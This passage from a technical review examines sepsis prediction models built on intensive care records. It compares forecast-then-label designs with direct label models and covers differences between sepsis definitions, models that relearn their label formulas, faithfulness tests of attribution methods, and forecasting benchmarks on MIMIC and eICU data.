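Staniek and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on whether the forecaster has learned any physiology. For each of three heart and blood pressure drugs, they set the dose at every forecast hour to a low value and then to a high one, kept the rest of the patient's data the same, and compared the forecasts for all the other variables. One of the drugs was norepinephrine, which physicians give to raise blood pressure, so the blood pressure forecast should rise with the dose.

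The researchers reported no significant change in blood pressure. They found only small shifts, all in other treatments. With more dobutamine, the model predicted less amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, and slightly more sedative, stomach medication and fiber. The amiodarone result reflects how physicians prescribe. The researchers point out that it fits the advice against giving dobutamine to patients with rhythm problems.

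The model may still have learned something about blood pressure despite this result. Norepinephrine raises blood pressure, but patients who receive more of it usually have lower pressure to begin with, so hospital records mix the drug's effect with the reason for giving it. A forecaster trained on such records learns what tends to happen next under the usual treatment. That is enough for an early warning, but a physician can't use it to predict what would happen if the treatment changed.

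### Different versions of Sepsis-3

The same forecasts can also give different labels under different versions of the rule. In a second version of the 2025 paper's example of the 75-year-old man, the researchers add a hypothetical diagnosis of chronic kidney disease and an exception that leaves the kidneys out of the total. The forecast urine output is still 150 mL, but the second-day total is now 5 and the label is "no sepsis".

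Researchers make less obvious choices when they turn Sepsis-3 into code. The definition does not specify when sepsis begins, which researchers need to know to build an early warning model. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, compared three readings, all in use. Sepsis can begin when the SOFA score has risen by 2, when physicians first suspect an infection, or at the earlier of these two times. In the same database, MIMIC-III, they found between 867 and 2,178 intensive care admissions with sepsis, depending on the reading.

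They then trained three kinds of direct label model on each reading to predict sepsis six hours ahead. The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks septic cases above others, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Sepsis begins at | Decision trees (LightGBM) | Neural network (LSTM) | Survival model (Cox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in SOFA score | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
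| Suspicion of infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| The earlier of the two | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

The decision trees did best on every reading. However, the survival model, which did worst on the easiest reading, still scored higher there (0.844) than the decision trees did on the hardest (0.829). Someone who found these two figures in separate papers would conclude that the survival model was better.

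Much of the gap came from the choice of patients. Cohen and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, so readings that put onset earlier excluded more people. When they applied the strictest exclusions to all three readings, the neural network's score for the suspicion of infection fell from 0.856 to 0.805, close to its 0.793 on the hardest reading. Changing the period around the suspicion in which they looked for a SOFA rise considerably changed the number of patients but made little difference to performance.

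Hospitals face the same problem with models already in their software. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained a commercial model on Sepsis-3 and scored it on 198,494 hospital visits using three definitions. Under Sepsis-3, sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits and the AUROC was 0.89. The figures were 1.2% and 0.94 under the definition for US hospital quality reports, and 2.0% and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. By AUROC, the model did best on a definition it was not trained on. The 2026 meta-analysis *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* concludes that sepsis definitions are different prediction targets and can't be used interchangeably.

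The new SOFA thresholds also affect when sepsis is diagnosed. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* reports on 33,701 patients who had sepsis under both the old and the revised score. The revised score put the diagnosis at the same time as the old one for 61% of them, earlier for 23% and later for 16%.

These results support the Heidelberg group's argument for an explicit rule. Cohen and colleagues had to train nine models to compare three readings. With forecast-then-label, a researcher can apply several versions of the rule to one set of forecasts and see which patients' labels change. A hospital could do the same before choosing a version, and a physician who disagreed with a label could check whether it depended on a debatable choice in the rule.

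This flexibility is limited because two of the three readings depend on when physicians first suspect an infection. If nobody suspects one yet, that time lies in the future, and the Heidelberg forecaster doesn't predict it because its 131 variables include several antibiotics but no blood cultures.

Developers of a direct label model can also make their labeling rule public by publishing the code that produced their training labels, as Cohen and colleagues did and urge others to do. But a forecast-then-label model can't run without its rule, so the working program has to include it, whereas a direct label model still runs if the code that produced its labels is lost after training.

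### A point forecast is not a probability

Because single forecasts carry no measure of certainty, the label can differ from what is most likely to happen.

Another worked example in the 2025 paper concerns a 63-year-old man whose creatinine goes from 1.4 on the first day to 1.1 on the second, which takes his kidney score from 1 to 0. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forecaster predicted the 1.1 and that its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. The threshold for 1 point is 1.2, a third of a standard deviation above the forecast:

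```
P(creatinine ≥ 1.2) = P(Z ≥ (1.2 − 1.1) / 0.3) = P(Z ≥ 0.33) ≈ 0.37
```

The screen would show a kidney score of 0, with a 37% chance that the real score will be at least 1.

With a single measurement and errors that are equally likely in both directions, the rule does at least choose the likelier side of the threshold. Once the rule adds up several organs, even this can fail. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the six organs has an independent 30% chance of getting worse by one point and otherwise stays the same. The likeliest outcome for every organ is no change, so a list of likeliest values gives a rise of 0 and the label "no sepsis". The chance of a rise of 2 or more is:

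```
P(no organ gets worse)       = 0.7^6            ≈ 0.12
P(exactly one gets worse)    = 6 × 0.3 × 0.7^5  ≈ 0.30
P(two or more get worse)     = 1 − 0.12 − 0.30  ≈ 0.58
```

Given a suspected infection, this patient will more likely than not meet the criteria for sepsis, but the label is "no sepsis". The arithmetic is correct, and each organ's forecast was the best single guess.

The 58% depends heavily on the assumption that the organs are independent. If all six always got worse together, the chance would be 30%. Even if they were independent, the chance would be about 22% if each organ also had a 30% chance of improving by one point. To give a probability of sepsis, a forecaster would therefore have to predict how the measurements move together, as well as a range for each one.

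Forecasts can also miss the worst value of each day, which the SOFA score uses. Training on squared error pulls forecasts toward the average, so a forecast blood pressure curve tends to be smoother than a real one and lacks its brief dips. If a model forecasts a mean arterial pressure of 75 mmHg for every hour of the day, with a standard deviation of 5, the forecast scores 0. But in any given hour, there is about a 16% chance that the real pressure is below 70, which would score at least 1. The chance of at least one such hour in the day would be 98% if the errors were independent from hour to hour, and 16% if the error stayed the same all day. A real patient's chance would be somewhere in between.

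Direct label models usually return a score on a continuous scale. The score is not necessarily a probability. In the hospital system that Dutta and colleagues studied, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. But staff can choose the score at which an alarm goes off. Cohen and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it caught 85% of the cases in the training data. To miss fewer cases, a hospital can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

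A forecast-then-label model that makes a single forecast has no such setting. Its developers could lower the required rise from 2 points to 1, but the label would no longer be Sepsis-3, and physicians could no longer check it against the published definition. Alternatively, the model could simulate many possible next days and apply the rule to each. The share of simulated days that end in sepsis would then serve as a probability. Each day's label would still follow exactly from that day's values, but the physician would have hundreds of simulated days to interpret instead of one.

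## Tests of explanations added after training

The usual alternative to forecast-then-label is a model that predicts the label directly and is explained afterward. Most of these explanations are attributions, which score how much each input contributed to the output. An attribution can misdescribe the model, and even an accurate one can give a physician no new information if the model has only relearned the formula behind its training labels. Members of the Heidelberg group documented such relearning before they published their forecaster, and suggested forecasting as a way to avoid it.

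### Models that relearn the definition

Researchers usually compute the labels for sepsis models from measurements that the models also receive as inputs. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, cite a review in which 21 of 22 studies took their sepsis labels from rules such as Sepsis-3. They argue that a model given the measurements in the rule will learn only the rule, and will fail when those measurements are missing. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, had earlier called this problem circularity and also found it in patent searches, where citations can be both an input and the basis of the label.

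Circularity differs from shortcut learning because bilirubin is a legitimate input for judging a patient's liver. The problem is that it is also used to compute the label.

The 2023 experiments used records of 620 patients from the surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim. To detect circularity, the researchers fitted generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each input:

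```
predicted score = f1(bilirubin) + f2(platelets) + f3(clotting test) + ...

fit = 1 − (squared error of the GAM) / (squared error of always predicting the average)
```

Each curve can bend freely, and plotting it shows what that input contributes. A fit of 100% means the GAM reproduces every label.

The researchers first fit GAMs to different combinations of candidate inputs and choose the combination that fits best, or the simplest if several tie. They then add the other candidates back and check whether the curves for those inputs go flat. A flat curve means an input adds nothing once the model has the measurements in the rule. An input that merely correlates with the label would not flatten the other inputs' curves.

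For the liver score, the candidate inputs were bilirubin, platelets, two liver enzymes and a clotting test. The five best combinations all fitted perfectly and included bilirubin, and the simplest was bilirubin alone. Without bilirubin, the other four inputs all contributed, but the fit was only 26%. When the researchers put bilirubin back, the other curves went flat, and the bilirubin curve rose in steps at the thresholds in the SOFA table.

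| Label | Inputs the test identified | Fit with them | Fit without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | Bilirubin | 100% | 26% |
| Kidney score | Creatinine and urine output | 95% | 25% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 98% | 6% |

The fit for the kidney score reaches only 95% because that score is the higher of two scores, one for creatinine and one for urine, and a generalized additive model (GAM) can only add them. If both measurements score 4, the kidney score should be 4, but the sum is 8.

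The Sepsis-3 result is more surprising, because the model with the 6% fit still had the patient's highest SOFA score of the past 24 hours as an input, and that score is half of the definition. The researchers counted any score of 2 or more as organ dysfunction, and nearly everyone in this unit was that ill. Of 28,122 observations with an infection, only 522 had a score below 2. In these data, "sepsis" therefore meant little more than "suspected infection", and the organ measurements barely affected the label.

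The same test works on a trained neural network, even without access to its training data. Hagmann and colleagues trained a network to output the liver score from 43 inputs, and the network was right for 97% of the test data. They then fitted GAMs to the network's predictions instead of the true labels. Bilirubin alone gave a fit of 99%, while the four other inputs most closely correlated with the predictions gave 40%.

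Finally, they withheld bilirubin from the trained network by replacing every patient's value with the average. The network then predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the share of cases whose true score was 0. A network trained without bilirubin reached only 76%, so the other 42 inputs gave almost no improvement in accuracy over always predicting 0.

Setting bilirubin to the average is a harsh test because the network can't distinguish an average value from a missing one. But hospital software that replaces missing values with averages would create the same problem.

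A more serious limit is that the labels and inputs in these experiments come from the same moment. An early warning model predicts a later label, which today's bilirubin does not fully determine. Hagmann and colleagues did not test whether circularity carries over to early warning models, but they expect it to because a patient's successive measurements resemble each other, especially when researchers fill gaps by carrying the last value forward.

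### Why the explanation still looks sensible

Suppose a hospital used the liver network and showed an attribution beside each score. For a patient with a bilirubin of 2.5 and a liver score of 2, a faithful method would give bilirubin far more weight than any other input. This explanation would be faithful, and physicians would find it plausible, but it would only repeat SOFA's definition of the liver score, in which higher bilirubin means a higher score.

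The SOFA table explains this score better than an attribution such as 0.9 for bilirubin, because the table includes the thresholds. A physician can see that a bilirubin of 2.5 lies between 2.0 and 6.0, and therefore how far it would have to fall to change the score.

When labels come from a formula, a model's agreement with medical knowledge may come from the formula too, though developers often cite it as a strength of the model. Researchers also can't expect such a model to reveal early signs of liver failure. Even if platelets or enzymes carry an early signal, training doesn't push the network to use it as long as bilirubin is enough to predict the label.

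A sensible-looking attribution can also be circular in a less direct way. *GARLIC* (2026) describes a model for intensive care data that assigns importance to its own inputs. In one septic patient, it gave high importance to the moments when the heart rate rose above 90, the temperature rose above 38°C and the white cell count fell below 4. These measurements are not part of the SOFA score, but all three are criteria for SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome), a set of signs of inflammation used in the older definition of sepsis. Staff who see these signs tend to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 labels use those orders to identify suspected infection. The model may therefore have learned when physicians start to suspect infection.

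The same case studies show high importance scores for measurements that were stable and normal. A reader can't tell from the plots whether the model relied on those values or the scores are wrong.

### What physicians call sepsis

If a model has only relearned the definition, its usefulness depends on how well the definition matches what physicians mean by sepsis. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues, 2022) checked this in the Mannheim unit. For a year from July 2016, the senior physician on duty recorded a working diagnosis for each patient every day at 2 p.m., choosing SIRS, one of three grades of sepsis, or neither. The physicians completed 7,291 questionnaires, covering 798 stays.

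Pairs of physicians who rated the same patients agreed almost perfectly on who had sepsis, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But they agreed only slightly on whether a patient had a suspected infection, the judgment that Sepsis-3 depends on.

The Sepsis-3 criteria identified 67% of the stays in which physicians diagnosed sepsis and correctly ruled out 94% of the others. When the criteria had to be met within the 24 hours before the first diagnosis, they identified only about 55% of cases. Among patients who developed sepsis during their stay, the people an early warning is meant for, Sepsis-3 and the older definition identified between 29% and 38%.

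The organ scores had little effect on these results. SOFA was 2 or higher in 98.5% of the questionnaires with a sepsis diagnosis, but also in 89.5% of those without one. Requiring a rise of 2 points instead did not change the agreement on timing. In 153 questionnaires, the physician suspected an infection in a patient with a SOFA score of at least 2 but did not diagnose sepsis. Lindner and colleagues think these physicians may have blamed something other than the infection for the patient's condition.

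The study covered a single unit where nearly half the stays were neurosurgical, and a working diagnosis is also an opinion. The results still count against any model that takes its labels from Sepsis-3, including a forecast-then-label model, which would reproduce the definition's disagreements with the physicians even if its forecasts were perfect.

The finding also helps researchers choose between the two remedies for circularity that Hagmann and colleagues proposed. The first is to keep the labels separate from the inputs, for instance by using physicians' diagnoses as labels. This addresses both the circularity and the flawed definition, but somebody has to fill in thousands of questionnaires. The second, forecasting, addresses the circularity without adding work at the bedside, but it still uses the flawed definition.

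Forecasting can also bring back a form of the problem if the training data contain values carried forward from the day before, because a forecaster can then score well just by copying its input. The 2024 Heidelberg forecaster avoided this because its training scored forecasts only against real measurements.

### Removing the inputs an explanation cites

Whether or not a model is circular, researchers can test an attribution by changing the inputs it ranks highest. Two measures are standard. Comprehensiveness is the change in the output when the researchers remove the cited inputs, and sufficiency is the change when they keep only those:

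```
comprehensiveness = f(all inputs) − f(all inputs except the cited ones)
sufficiency       = f(all inputs) − f(cited inputs only)
```

Suppose a model predicts that a patient has an 80% risk of death, and the attribution cites three blood pressure readings. If the predicted risk falls to 30% without those readings, comprehensiveness is 0.50 (0.80 − 0.30). If the prediction is 75% with those readings alone, sufficiency is 0.05 (0.80 − 0.75). A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

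Neither measure detects circularity. Withholding bilirubin from the Mannheim network was in effect a comprehensiveness test, and an attribution to bilirubin would have passed it easily.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both measures to compare six attribution methods on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They trained three kinds of neural network on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Each comparison used about 1,000 samples.

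The methods work in quite different ways:

- Integrated Gradients moves the inputs step by step from a neutral starting point to the patient's real values and adds up each input's effect along the way.
- Kernel SHAP estimates an input's average effect when it joins different combinations of the other inputs.
- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behavior around the patient's record.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity for a neutral input, layer by layer.
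- Chefer's method combines gradients with attention weights, the numbers some networks use to decide how much each part of the record counts. It therefore works only on the six combinations whose models have attention.
- GIM adjusts the gradients because attention can compensate for a missing input and hide its importance.

The researchers scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which would be 0.475 in the blood pressure example. They also included a baseline that picked inputs at random.

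| Method | Beat random choice | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Chefer's method | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME, which is standard in medical research, did worse than random choice in a third of the combinations. A physician could not tell this from a LIME chart. DeepLIFT did worse than random choice three times, all on models with attention, so a method's performance on one kind of network is a poor predictor of its performance on another.

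Fan and colleagues advise against SHAP and LIME partly because both methods are slow. They estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. That matters when auditing a model on a whole population, but a single patient's prediction would take about eight seconds with SHAP and two with LIME, which is fast enough for bedside use. The stronger objection is that Integrated Gradients was more faithful than LIME in every combination and more faithful than SHAP in seven of nine.

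### How to remove a measurement

A test can remove an input, such as a blood pressure reading, by deleting it, replacing it with a typical value or replacing it with another reading from the same patient. The choice can change which explanation method scores best. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, tried all three on five models, with 28,626 stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. The models used the first 48 hours of a stay to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than a week.

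Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a small number of components. Each of the 1,280 components covers a few variables and up to four time periods. One combined rising creatinine and urea with falling urine output, and a language model labeled it acute kidney injury. A separate selector picks the components that matter most for a given prediction.

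The table gives results for one of the five models, a transformer without pretraining. Each number is the comprehensiveness score averaged over different shares of removed inputs, so higher is better. TSR is a gradient method that also weighs whole time steps, Dynamask searches for the inputs whose removal changes the prediction most, and TimeSHAP is a version of SHAP for sequences.

| Method | Reading deleted | Replaced by the variable's median | Replaced by the patient's nearest reading |
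|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.197 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| Attention weights | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| TSR | 0.112 | 0.098 | 0.063 |
| Dynamask | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.019 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Random choice | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

Attention weights nearly tied for first place when the researchers deleted readings, but fell to fourth when they substituted the nearest reading. Integrated Gradients ranked first only when they substituted the median. This is less surprising because they had also used the median as the method's neutral starting point, so the method and the test made almost the same comparison. On another model, STraTS, Dynamask scored 0.252 with deletion, far ahead of every other method, but only 0.034 with the nearest reading.

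Yeo and colleagues prefer the nearest reading because it keeps the record realistic. By that standard, their method came first on four of the five models. On STraTS it scored 0.016, against 0.071 for TSR.

Their method also had an advantage in this comparison, because its selector learns to choose components whose removal changes the prediction, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures. To check how much this contributed, the researchers trained a selector with the same objective directly on the model's internal activity, without the autoencoder's components. That selector scored only 0.038, so the objective alone does not account for the result.

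The study measured plausibility separately, by checking whether the highest-ranked inputs were readings that SOFA counts as severe. On STraTS, the WinIT method matched SOFA best, with an AUROC of 0.621, but its faithfulness score of 0.032 was less than half that of TSR. On a second model, WinIT again ranked first for plausibility but was well behind the leader for faithfulness. A hospital that chose an explanation method by its agreement with SOFA would have picked a less faithful one both times. The mistake would be worse for a sepsis model, since a match with SOFA could reflect circularity.

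Good labels can also make an explanation more persuasive without making it more faithful. Four clinicians gave a sample of 30 component labels average ratings of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. Clinicians and a language model judge mostly preferred written explanations based on the components to ones based on Integrated Gradients. Without the labels, the components no longer clearly beat ordinary attributions.

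### When a measurement mattered

The measures described so far treat each reading as either present or absent, but a reading's position in the sequence can also matter. *OrdShap* (2025) points out that attribution methods keep the order of the inputs fixed, so they mix up the effect of a value with that of its position. A creatinine of 2.0 might get a high score because 2.0 is high, or because it was the last result in the record, which the model always gives more weight.

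*Interpreting Sepsis Prediction through Positional Explanation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this idea to sepsis. It splits each attribution into a "what" score for the measurement and a "when" score for its position. The researchers used the method on three models (Mamba, GPT-2 and MedGemma) and two datasets (PhysioNet and MC-MED). They report that it agrees better with clinical expertise and reveals positional biases that standard methods hide. An earlier workshop version, *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction*, reports higher faithfulness scores than existing methods for Mamba and GPT-2.

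The separate scores would help clinicians identify which change in the patient set off an alarm, as clinicians in Toronto had asked. Knowing about the position biases is probably more useful to developers, who can correct them. The agreement with clinical expertise is evidence only that the explanations are plausible. The researchers also suggest that their method reveals early warning signs of deterioration, but it would be sensible to test the data for circularity before treating those signs as medical findings.

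### Explaining the forecaster

Attribution methods could explain why the forecaster predicted a urine output of 150 mL for the 75-year-old man, which a forecast-then-label display does not show. Researchers would have to apply these methods to the forecast rather than the label. The label is set by thresholds, so a tiny change in an input almost never changes it, and a gradient method would almost always return scores of zero. The forecast is a continuous number, which suits these methods well.

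The result could distinguish between reasons that look identical on the screen. Suppose the forecast rises from 150 to 900 mL when researchers remove the afternoon's urine readings, but hardly moves when they alter the markers that record which tests staff ordered. The forecaster would then be responding to the patient's kidney function rather than to what staff chose to measure.

A full set of attributions for the 2024 forecaster would be impractical because it would link each of the 3,144 forecasts to every input, producing almost 20 million scores per patient. A display could explain only the forecasts that change the label, which for this man are those of urine output. The attribution would also have to trace each forecast back to the first day, because the forecaster uses each predicted hour as input for the next. Otherwise, the explanation for the last hour might be just that the hour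 before it was low.

No published study appears to have tested explanations added after training in a forecast-then-label model. In their drug experiment, Staniek and colleagues changed the forecaster's inputs, but they compared average forecasts for high and low doses and did not explain any individual forecast. Yeo and colleagues trained three of their five models to forecast values two hours ahead, then retrained them to predict death, readmission or a long stay. They explained only those final predictions.

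Their results suggest that faithfulness scores for direct label models may not apply to forecasters. Two of the models were identical except that one had first learned to forecast. With the nearest reading as the replacement, the score for attention weights was 0.053 without the forecasting stage and 0.019 with it. The score for Integrated Gradients fell less, from 0.060 to 0.051.

How a reading is removed would matter even more for the Heidelberg forecaster. Deleting a reading also switches off its marker, so the forecast could change because of the lost value or because of the apparent decision not to measure. Researchers could separate the two effects by running the test twice, once deleting both the reading and its marker, and once replacing the value but keeping the marker.

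## Forecasting experiments and the labels they give

A list of forecast measurements can help a physician only if the forecasts are reasonably accurate. In 2024, Staniek and colleagues tested 28 forecasters on MIMIC-III and 16 on eICU, and traced the errors from the measurements to the SOFA scores and then to the sepsis labels. Their best forecaster predicted SOFA scores about as well as a direct model, but on eICU its sepsis labels were hardly more accurate than if it had never predicted sepsis.

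### The forecasters

To train the models, the researchers moved a 48-hour window, half observed and half forecast, along each stay in four-hour steps, for up to five days from admission. They trained on 28,708 stays from MIMIC-III and 49,730 from eICU, and kept 8,880 and 15,541, respectively, for the final test.

Some models take the record as input in the form of the hourly table described earlier, while others take it as a list of triplets, each holding a time, a variable and a value. The list has no blanks to fill and keeps the exact time of every reading.

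A model can forecast the 24 hours all at once or step by step. An all-at-once model computes each hour separately from the record. A step-by-step model, like the one described earlier, uses each forecast hour as input for the next. Many forecasting researchers had avoided the step-by-step method for long forecasts because a mistake in the first hour can spread to all the later ones.

How far mistakes spread depends on how the model is trained. The standard method, teacher forcing, gives the model the real values of the preceding hours while it learns to forecast the next one. This never trains the model to work from its own imperfect forecasts, which are all it would have on a ward. Student forcing trains it on its own forecasts instead. In the version that worked best, called model 16, the researchers also used errors at later hours to correct the earlier forecasts that had led to them.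 The table shows selected MIMIC-III results.

| Input | Forecast | Training | Error, all variables | Error, organ scores | Sepsis accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Step by step | Student forcing with feedback from later hours (model 16) | 6.22 | 2.50 | 90.3% |
| Table | Step by step | Student forcing | 7.46 | 3.38 | 89.0% |
| Table | Step by step | Teacher forcing | 11.91 | 9.24 | 66.2% |
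| Table | All at once | – | 8.79 | 6.02 | 85.9% |
| Triplets | Step by step | Student forcing | 6.88 | 2.87 | 89.6% |
| Triplets | All at once | – | 7.33 | 2.83 | 90.1% |
| Table | All at once (Informer, an existing model) | – | 6.35 | 2.62 | 85.8% |
| Table | All at once (simple linear model) | – | 8.49 | 5.00 | 77.3% |

The error for all variables is the sum of squared errors over everything staff measured in an hour, with each error in units of that variable's standard deviation. Staff measured about 14 of the 131 variables in an average hour, so a total of 6.22 means a squared error of roughly 0.43 per measurement, or a typical error of two-thirds of a standard deviation. A model that always forecast the average would score around 14. The organ score error is the sum of squared errors over the six SOFA organ scores. An error of one point on two or three organs per patient would give about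 2.5.

Model 16's error grew only slightly over the day, from 6.12 in the first eight hours to 6.28 in the next 16 hours. Longer simulations can be less stable. *EHRWorld* (2026) describes pronounced error drift when general-purpose language models simulate an entire hospital stay.

On eICU, model 16 again had the lowest organ score error (2.02) and the highest sepsis accuracy, but six other models had a lower error over all variables. So the model that best forecasts all variables together may not be the best at forecasting the 15 variables in the SOFA score.

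The feedback from later hours also makes individual forecasts harder to interpret. Training adjusts the 9 a.m. forecasts partly for their own accuracy and partly for how much they help the forecasts for the rest of the day. If staff rarely measure a variable, training does little to make its forecast accurate, so the model could use the forecast value to pass along other information. The researchers did not test for this form of leakage.

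They tested their claim that the same forecasts can serve several definitions by applying a second rule, the SAPS-II score of illness severity, without retraining. Model 16 did best on both databases, with a typical error of about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 120. Swapping the rule therefore works in practice, but it is hard to tell whether 9 points is a good result without a direct SAPS-II model for comparison.

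### Forecasting against direct SOFA prediction

To test whether forecasting reduces accuracy, Staniek and colleagues also trained a model with the same kind of encoder to output the total SOFA score directly. The table gives the mean squared error of the total score.

| Database | Forecasts, then the SOFA table | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| eICU | 2.29 | 2.67 |
| MIMIC-III | 2.70 | 2.59 |

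All four figures correspond to a typical error of 1.5 to 1.6 points out of 24. Forecasting was better on one database and slightly worse on the other, so it seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all. However, the researchers compared it with only one direct model, and they did not train a direct model to predict sepsis itself.

The scoring also favored the forecaster, because the researchers left out forecasts of anything that staff did not measure on the second day. If nobody repeats a patient's bilirubin test, for example, the liver score from the record is 0 by default. The predicted liver score is also 0, even if the model forecast a bilirubin of 8, because that forecast is omitted. The direct model does not have this advantage, because it has to predict a score that depends partly on which tests staff will run. The researchers suggest the omitted forecasts as a possible reason for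 the direct model's worse result on eICU.

### Sepsis labels recomputed

Accuracy is a poor measure of sepsis prediction because most patients do not meet the criteria. The appendix to the 2024 paper gives the numbers of correct and incorrect labels, which allow a better assessment of model 16.

| | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored | 828 | 3,789 |
| Patients who met the sepsis criteria | 125 | 372 |
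| Cases the model caught | 85 (68%) | 90 (24%) |
| False alarms | 40 | 72 |
| Accuracy | 90.34% | 90.66% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no sepsis" | 84.90% | 90.18% |

On eICU, the model missed three-quarters of the cases. It labeled 18 more patients correctly than a program that always answers "no sepsis", a difference well within the margin of error. The other 15 models did worse than that program. Model 16 raised few false alarms. When it predicted sepsis, it was right 56% of the time, in a group where 10% of patients met the criteria.

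On eICU, model 16 had a lower F1 score (33.71) than the version without feedback from later hours (34.15), although the paper says that model 16 also outperforms all its competitors in these detailed results. The F1 score combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that were right.

The MIMIC-III result is much better, but the paper is inconsistent about how many patients it covers. The text reports 345 test patients with a suspected infection, but the numbers in the appendix add up to 828. The published margin of error, about ±2 percentage points, fits 828 patients. With 345, it would be about ±3 points.

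On MIMIC-III, seven of the 16 models in the appendix caught exactly 84 of the 125 cases, although their organ score errors ranged from 2.6 to 10.8. If catching a case depended mainly on good forecasts, the counts should vary more. One possible explanation is the rule that an unmeasured organ gets 0 points, which means even a rough forecast can raise the second day's total. The published results don't show whether patients with unmeasured organs account for the 84.

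The results cover only patients whose physicians suspected an infection within a day of admission. These were about a quarter of the eICU test stays and, according to the appendix, 9% of those in MIMIC-III. The experiment therefore measures how well the models predict organ deterioration in patients already suspected of having an infection. It leaves out patients who pick up an infection on the second day, though a hospital would want an early warning for them too.

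### The missing baseline

Staniek and colleagues compared their models with Informer, Autoformer and two linear models, but report no baseline that repeats each patient's last measured value. That baseline would be useful because a physician without a model might reasonably expect tomorrow's creatinine to be like today's.

For the sepsis labels, we estimate that this baseline would have an accuracy close to 84.90% on MIMIC-III and 90.18% on eICU, because repeating the last value would almost always give "no sepsis". SOFA uses the worst value of each day, so a second day that repeats the last reading of the first can hardly score worse than the first. Urine output is an exception because it is a daily total.

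Other studies suggest that repeating the last value is a strong baseline for some measurements and a weak one for others. In *Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins*, Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues (2025) compared this baseline with DT-GPT, a language model they had trained to forecast measurements. For three intensive care variables over 24 hours, the baseline's errors were 17% to 35% larger than DT-GPT's. But for lactate dehydrogenase, a blood test in their lung cancer data, only two of the 14 other methods did better than the baseline.

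*ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that the result can also depend on the hospital. Its model predicts whether a vital sign, such as heart rate, will cross the average for all patients in the coming hours. On eICU, the dataset it was trained on, the model predicted this better than the last measured value did in 11 of 12 comparisons. On MIMIC-IV, without retraining, it did better in one of nine comparisons and worse in two. In a sample of the eICU records, the recorded heart rate changed in 57% of hours and creatinine in only 4%, so for laboratory tests it is often hard to improve on the last value.

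### Changing the drug doses

The drug experiment described earlier is an intervention test on the forecaster. Staniek and colleagues set the low and high doses of dopamine, dobutamine and norepinephrine at the first and third quartiles of recorded doses. They compared forecasts averaged over the day and strictly corrected for the number of comparisons.

Only dobutamine had significant effects, and they were tiny. The average forecast of amiodarone fell by 0.11 standard deviations, and the average forecasts of the other affected treatments rose by about 0.09. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen high-dose forecast would have less amiodarone than a randomly chosen low-dose one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

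Since the tests could detect a shift of 0.09, any effect on blood pressure was probably smaller than that. The experiment revealed relations only between treatments, although the researchers believe it proves their model can capture relations between variables.

SOFA gives points for the norepinephrine dose itself, so raising a patient's forecast dose from 0 to 0.15 µg/kg/min adds at least 3 circulation points. That can be enough to change the label to sepsis, even though the forecast blood pressure hardly moves. The label rule would pass an intervention test of this kind, and a physician might wrongly conclude that the whole model has learned the effects of norepinephrine.

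Later models have not solved the problem. *FlatASCEND* (2026) reports that 4 of 10 drug effects went in the wrong direction in a test on simulated patient records. Li and colleagues replaced the treatments in real eICU records with simulated doses and added responses of known size, so they knew the right answers. They tested whether 16 standard methods could predict the effect of a dosing regime that no patient had received. None did better than predicting no effect. A separate method succeeded, but only after the researchers gave it information about how they had generated the responses.

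### Counting simulated futures

A single forecast can give the label "no sepsis" even when sepsis is more likely than not, as the earlier threshold calculations showed. A model that simulates many futures can give a probability instead. The usual design turns a patient's record into a sequence of coded events, such as a diagnosis, a drug order, a test result or the passage of a few hours. From millions of such sequences, the model learns how likely each possible next event is. To simulate a future, a program draws one event according to these probabilities, adds it to the record and repeats. Each run gives a different future, and the estimated risk is the share of futures that contain the outcome:

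```
risk = futures with the outcome / all simulated futures
```

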